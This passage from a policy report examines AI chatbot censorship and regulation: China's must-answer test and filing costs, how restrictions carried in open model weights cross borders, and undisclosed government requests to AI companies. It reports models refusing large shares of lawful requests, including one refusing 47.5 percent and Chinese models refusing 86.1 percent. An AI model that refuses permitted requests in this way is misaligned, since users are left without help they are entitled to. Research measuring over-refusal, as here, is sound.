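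Companies also refuse too many requests when they face no comparable legal threat. Claude Opus 4 refused 47.5 percent of the Board's requests for critical material about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *That Violates My Policies*, an earlier report from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, found that companies' own vague rules often led to undue restrictions, and that some models had become more open by April 2025. A company that fears bad publicity has much the same reason to refuse as one that fears a fine, but it can change its own policy without waiting for the law to change.

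China's must-answer test, which allows a model to refuse at most 5 percent of a set of permitted questions, is a direct attempt to correct the incentive to refuse too often. In the formula, it raises $B$, the penalty for a needless refusal. If $B$ were 25 instead of 1, the provider would refuse only when the risk exceeded 20 percent.

Yet Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the lawful requests set in China. They could still pass the test because providers write the must-answer questions themselves and need not include requests for help with a petition or a critical letter. The test also applies mainly before launch. After launch, a prohibited answer can bring a fine or suspension, but Chinese law sets no specific penalty for a needless refusal. $B$ is therefore high during the test and low afterwards.

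The formula also leaves out the option of answering with the government's account. If the argument is right, a company under pressure from both sides would choose that option, and something similar happened across the four generations of Qwen. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the refusal limit caused the change, and the newer models' length and size may explain part of it. But a limit on refusals does not guarantee that users learn more.

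A state that wants to protect lawful speech would have to examine the content of answers as well as count refusals. This is risky where the state also decides which account of history is correct. An independent auditor could at least check whether an answer includes basic facts, such as the number of arrests during a protest, without judging any opinion in it.

### How restrictions cross borders

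Suppose a company in Berlin downloads a Chinese model and builds a homework helper on its own servers. The downloaded weights include the effects of the developer's fine-tuning but not its keyword filter. If the developer trained the model to give the Chinese government's account of the Hong Kong protests, a German pupil may receive that account from an app with no visible connection to China.

The Oversight Board ran both DeepSeek models on Google's cloud with the platform's content filters switched off. The models still refused about a third of the requests about restrictive states, and every yes-or-no answer they gave about protesting China's authorities advised against it. Those restrictions were almost certainly in the weights. The models that Yang and colleagues tested were also open-weight, and any company can build on them. Qiu and colleagues warned in 2025 that other products could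 inherit DeepSeek's restrictions without their users knowing.

A filter can still affect people abroad if they use the provider's own service. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country, the service returned an error, which suggests that a filter had blocked the question before it reached the model. These users can switch to another host, as Spörer did when Kimi's own interface refused his requests, but switching doesn't remove a restriction in the model's weights.

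Removing a restriction takes further training, which is feasible. Ko notes that Perplexity has offered a version of DeepSeek with fewer restrictions. But a company has to know a restriction exists before it can decide to remove it, and a developer who tests a homework helper only on algebra and grammar won't find out how it describes Xinjiang.

Restrictions can also reach people who use American models rather than Chinese ones. Censored text enters the American models' training data, and their developers may train them to be careful about politics in dangerous places. The Oversight Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want flyers for a protest against China or Saudi Arabia. Australian law allows the protest, but the models the Board tested would be less likely to help with these flyers than with flyers against the British government.

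This limits what national rules can achieve. China's rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but they can still affect a model's answers when its weights are used elsewhere. A European regulator can require the Berlin company to assess its homework helper, but the company cannot inspect the training data or find out why the model answers as it does. At most, it can test the model on the subjects its users will ask about and retrain it where the answers are poor.

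### Government requests that remain secret

Outsiders could more easily distinguish legal pressure from other causes if they knew what governments ask of AI companies. In 2026 the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026).

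The Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to get users' prompts or models' responses, to have a model produce or withhold particular information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal basis and for examples. None of the agencies provided this information.

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of four in India, and the UK's Home Office and Ofcom | They had no such information or no relevant policy |
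| India's Election Commission | Exempt because of commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, a position it kept on appeal |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Answering would cost too much, and it did not reply to a narrower request |
| London's Metropolitan Police | It had no relevant policy, and would neither confirm nor deny holding the other information |
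| South Africa's communications department | No formal response |

These answers do not show that governments are secretly steering chatbots. An agency that reported having no information may never have made such a request, or it may have made one informally or read the question narrowly. India's technology ministry reported having no such information or policy, although it has sent Grok at least one notice, about reporting duties. The Election Commission's reply is harder to interpret because it cited commercial confidence, which would be an odd reason to give if it had no records.

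The Board chose countries with workable information laws, so it learned nothing about requests from the five restrictive states in its study. Information about those requests would have to come from the companies, which so far disclose little. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, under which it may tell affected users unless the law forbids it. Neither company's figures show whether an official has asked it to change what a model says about a politician.

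The Oversight Board wants companies to publish such requests at every stage, from training to the running service. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which country's law imposed it. A company could do this fairly easily for a filter it installed after an official order, but it would struggle with a restriction that a model picked up from its training data, because there would be no order to disclose and the company might not know the restriction was there.

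## The work and cost of compliance

China's test takes one person a little over three months if the provider does only the published minimum. Waiting for a filing number probably costs most companies more than the test does, and employing staff to monitor the service afterwards can also cost more.

### Hours of work for one text model

The reference appendix of TC260's 2025 standard gives minimum quantities for most of the manual work, but not the time each item takes. The minutes in this table are assumptions.

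| Task | Minimum number | Assumed minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the keyword library | 10,000 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Write the three banks of test questions | 3,000 | 5 | 250 |
| Judge answers from the general bank | 1,000 | 3 | 50 |
| Judge refusals | 600 | 1 | 10 |
| Check training items | 4,000 | 3 | 200 |
| Total | | | 560 |

The 560 hours equal 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. Halving or doubling the time for every item would change the total to 280 or 1,120 hours. At an assumed labour cost of 100 yuan an hour, 560 hours would cost 56,000 yuan (about $7,900). This would be a negligible expense for leading Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu, which have raised billions of yuan in single funding rounds, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026).

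A company can save most of the time it spends writing questions, because the standard requires people to judge some of the answers but not to write the questions. If a language model drafts the questions and an employee spends one minute checking each, the total falls to 360 hours.

Other work could easily raise the estimate again. Under the standard, assessors also check at least 4,000 training items for personal information and at least 4,000 for sensitive personal information. If the samples are separate and each item takes one minute, this adds 133 hours. A person must also approve every labelled example used for safety fine-tuning. The standard sets no minimum number of examples, but a company with 20,000 would need another 333 hours at one minute each. The estimate also leaves out the filing documents and any retraining after a failed test.

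The largest uncertainty is how many questions officials want. The Wall Street Journal report of July 2024 quoted by Language Log put the total at 25,000 to 80,000, including those the model should decline. At five minutes each, writing them would take 2,083 to 6,667 hours, compared with 250 for the published minimum. Few companies would write that many by hand, which may be one reason they pay outsiders for help.

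Companies must update the keyword library every week and the question banks every month, but the standard does not specify how much must change. A company that replaces 1 percent of its keywords each week and 5 percent of its questions each month needs about 176 hours a year for these updates.

### Images, languages and updates

When a company adds images or a second language, the only part of the minimum work that grows is the check of training items, which increases with each type of data. The 2,000, 500 and 500 questions are totals for the whole service, so the company can meet them by replacing some Chinese text questions with English or image questions. The last column below assumes that the company goes beyond the minimum and tests the addition as thoroughly as the original.

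| Change | Extra hours at the minimum | Extra hours with thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 510 |
| Second language | 0 | 210 |
| Important update | 60 | 260 |

Thorough testing for images requires a second full set of questions and judgements. For each added language, it requires translating all 3,000 questions at two minutes each, compiling another keyword library and judging another sample of answers. An important update takes 60 hours if the company can reuse its questions and has not changed its training data, and 260 hours if it has to check new data. Four such updates a year would take 240 to 1,040 hours.

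The zero in the table reflects a weakness in the standard. A company that adds English without doing any extra work still complies, even though it now tests its Chinese answers less thoroughly.

### How long companies wait for a filing number

The shortest published waiting time is the two-month average that Beijing's city government announced at a press conference in February 2026. The government said the average filing time had fallen from four months and credited one-to-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). It is unclear from the summary when the city starts counting. If it starts when it accepts a complete set of documents, the average excludes the months a company spends preparing them.

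Consultants give longer times. Tech Jack Solutions estimates three to six months for a full filing, two to three for registration, and two to five or more for the older algorithm filing. A company that finishes the algorithm filing before starting the full one could therefore wait five to eleven months or more. Sabio says only that a full filing takes "several months" and warns that no national office guarantees a processing time. Both firms advise companies on compliance, so long estimates help their business. Beijing also has an interest in the estimates, since short ones help its reputation.

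The most direct company account comes from an employee of an AI firm in Hangzhou, who told the Financial Times in 2024 that the firm's model had failed the first round of testing for unclear reasons. It passed the second after months of "guessing and adjusting", NBC Chicago reported. This is one anonymous interview from the early days of the procedure, but it describes a difficulty that the estimate of hours leaves out. A company that doesn't know why its model failed cannot plan how much retraining it needs.

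A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings, which has grown a great deal since. Beijing's totals do not show whether its faster processing has lasted. The city's count of filed models rose from 163 on 11 November 2025 to 216 by 28 February 2026, or about 15 a month, and then to 259 by 23 July, or about nine a month. Fewer companies may have applied, or reviews may have slowed again.

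### Agencies that prepare companies for the test

A Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, summarised by 9to5Mac, described a "cottage industry" of specialised agencies that help AI companies pass the test. People familiar with the matter compared the work to preparing for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* calls this bypassing the test in its headline, but its text describes agencies helping companies train their chatbots to meet the requirements.

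Agencies were guiding technology companies through the process before the 2025 standard. The Financial Times quoted staff at such groups in July 2024, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Neither report gives the agencies' prices or client numbers.

The CAC does not publish the answers that local officials reject, but an agency that has taken several models through the procedure knows which ones they rejected. A start-up filing for the first time can learn this only by failing the procedure or paying an agency.

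Beijing offers some of this help free. The city's internet office has set up four "service stations" that explain the rules, guide companies through filing, review draft documents and provide safety testing, according to *259 Models Filed, Over 1.4 Billion Calls a Day* (2026), from the city government's news account, Beijing Fabu. Li Degang, the office's deputy director, said the stations had greatly shortened filing and reduced its cost, but gave no figures. The city has also held nearly 30 lectures and similar events, reaching more than 1,800 companies.

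The office now wants to let the stations approve registrations themselves on a trial basis. It would inspect a sample of their decisions and assess each station annually on the number of registrations and the quality of the products. Counting registrations gives a station a reason to approve doubtful applications, so the trial's value will depend on how thorough the inspections are.

### Costs after launch

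Providers run tests a few times a year but have to check messages all day. The leading models in Beijing handle more than 1.4 billion calls a day, according to Beijing Fabu. Running a classifier on every prompt and every answer would mean more than 2.8 billion checks a day. The computing cost of each check depends on the classifier. Assuming one check costs 2 percent as much as writing the answer, checking both the prompt and the answer would add 4 percent to the computing bill.

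Human reviewers cost more than software. At a false alarm rate of 4 percent, close to the rates in published tests, classifiers would wrongly flag 56 million of those prompts a day, too many for people to read. If the software instead passed only one prompt in 10,000 to a reviewer, who spent a minute on it, the providers would together need 2,333 hours of review a day, or about 290 people working eight-hour shifts. At one prompt in 100,000, they would need about 29. A provider's staff costs therefore depend heavily on how many doubtful cases it leaves to the software.

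Providers cannot easily send this work to cheaper reviewers abroad. In a study of China's online censorship, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that software scans content first and people make the final judgement, especially in ambiguous cases. Chinese internet users write about politics in slang and coded language that people from outside the culture often can't understand.

Keeping logs is cheap by comparison. If each exchange takes up four kilobytes, 1.4 billion exchanges a day fill 5.6 terabytes, which large providers can store easily. Handling complaints takes more labour. If one in 10,000 of a service's million daily users complains and each complaint takes 15 minutes, the provider needs 25 hours of work a day, or about three full-time employees.

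Removal deadlines add a cost that hardly depends on the number of orders. To meet India's three-hour limit, a company must have someone on duty all 168 hours of the week. With a 40-hour working week, that takes 4.2 people, or at least five once holidays and illness are included. If the person who judges the order cannot also block the page, the company needs ten. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, too few to keep one person on duty around the clock.

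The DSA's yearly audits and risk assessments can also be expensive, but only services with tens of millions of users in the European Union have to pay for them, while a Chinese start-up has to meet the test's minimums before it has any users.

### Large firms, start-ups and firms that use a filed model

A large provider can spread the 560 hours of testing over a hundred million users, while a start-up may have only a few thousand. But even for a start-up, the delay is a bigger problem than the testing. Suppose a company with 20 employees waits four months for its filing number. It pays for 80 months of work while it waits, compared with a little over three for the test. Most of the staff can do something useful in the meantime. Even if only a quarter of their time is lost, that is 20 months of work, about six times as much as the test takes.

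The delay can also make it harder to raise money. Han Kun advised AI companies in March 2026 that licences and filings had become the first thing investors' lawyers examine. It called the filing a generative AI service's "identity card" and warned that a serious gap in compliance can delay a deal. A start-up without a filing may therefore struggle to raise the money it needs to get one, which leaves companies that already have both in a much better position.

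A start-up can avoid most of this by building on a model that another company has filed. It then needs only to register, which Tech Jack Solutions estimates takes two to three months. Many have done this. By June 2025, local offices had registered 233 applications and the CAC had filed 439 services, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). By the end of October 2026, registrations had roughly quadrupled and filings had nearly tripled.

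The lighter route gives companies a reason to pay for access to a filed model even when running an open model on their own servers would be cheaper, since self-hosting can require a full filing. This helps the companies that sell such access, including Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. A start-up on this route also inherits its supplier's limits on politically sensitive subjects. It can seldom remove them without retraining the model, which may then require a full filing. It can choose among suppliers, though, because many companies have filed models.

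Bit Wise expected the burden to change what companies build. Products for the public face much stricter requirements than products for businesses, so some companies might concentrate on business customers, or launch abroad first while they wait for approval in China. Either choice would leave the Chinese public with fewer products or a longer wait for them.

### Foreign firms

In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" if they brought their own models. Device makers that used approved Chinese models would find approval "simple and straightforward", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024).

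Apple took the second route, and it was still slow. Reports that Alibaba was building the main system for Apple appeared in February 2025. The CAC announced the filing 17 months later, in July 2026, and an unnamed source told Reuters that the service would use models from both Alibaba and Baidu, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). Apple then announced a test version with some of the features for early November. Engineering and business negotiations probably took up part of those 17 months, so the total does not show how fast the regulator worked.

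The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Apple's sales much. Its phone shipments in China rose 24.4 percent year over year in the second quarter of 2026, when the service still lacked clearance and the overall market was shrinking. A foreign company whose only product is a chatbot would have had nothing to sell there while it waited for clearance.

Mercedes-Benz also relied on a Chinese supplier. Its in-car assistant, built on a ByteDance model, was the first model from a foreign company to get approval in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (November 2025). By then the city had 163 filed models.

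Foreign companies that want to use their own models have more to arrange than Chinese ones. According to Sabio, they need to find a Chinese company to apply, obtain internet licences, host the service in China, and document overseas training data in enough detail. If the model belongs to someone else, its owner must cooperate too, and may not want to show its training data to Chinese officials. Sabio considers it most practical for many foreign companies to use an already filed model through a Chinese subsidiary. The rules therefore bring business to Chinese developers.

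### Whether the rules slow Chinese AI

China's AI industry has grown since July 2024, when a Wall Street Journal headline warned that the country risked "strangling" it. That growth makes a strong version of the claim hard to defend. The CAC filed about 50 services a month between June 2025 and October 2026. A government official quoted in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) said that worldwide downloads of China's open models had passed 10 billion by July 2026.

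Neither figure shows that the rules impose little burden. The Interim Measures exempt development work, and people abroad can download a Chinese model without any filing, so the downloads mainly show that developers kept producing models other people wanted. The count of filed services leaves out companies that gave up or never tried. Under lighter rules, China might have had more chatbots, or had them sooner.

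The procedure probably slows a company's first launch much more than its later updates, which need at most a new in-house assessment under the 2025 standard. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing details of only one service, according to CCTV.com's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026). Developers must have updated far more models than that, so most updates evidently went ahead without a published change to the filing.

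Officials also worry about the cost. People familiar with the government's thinking told the Wall Street Journal that the authorities did not want to regulate too much, because this could extinguish innovation and leave China a second-tier AI power behind the United States (Woo, 2025, *China is worried AI threatens party rule*). Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which relies on the same report, attributes the hesitation only to "some officials".

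Their public actions partly fit that account. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs. Beijing's guidance and free stations followed, which made filing easier. But the CAC also targeted unfiled models in its 2026 campaign, which made it riskier to avoid filing.

A larger reform, which would require full filing only for high-risk models, has not appeared. The lawyer who described the backlog to Bit Wise said the CAC was considering this change, much as it had relaxed its security reviews of data exports in spring 2024 after falling behind on them. More than two years later, the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 still divides services by whether they call an already filed model, and does not mention risk.
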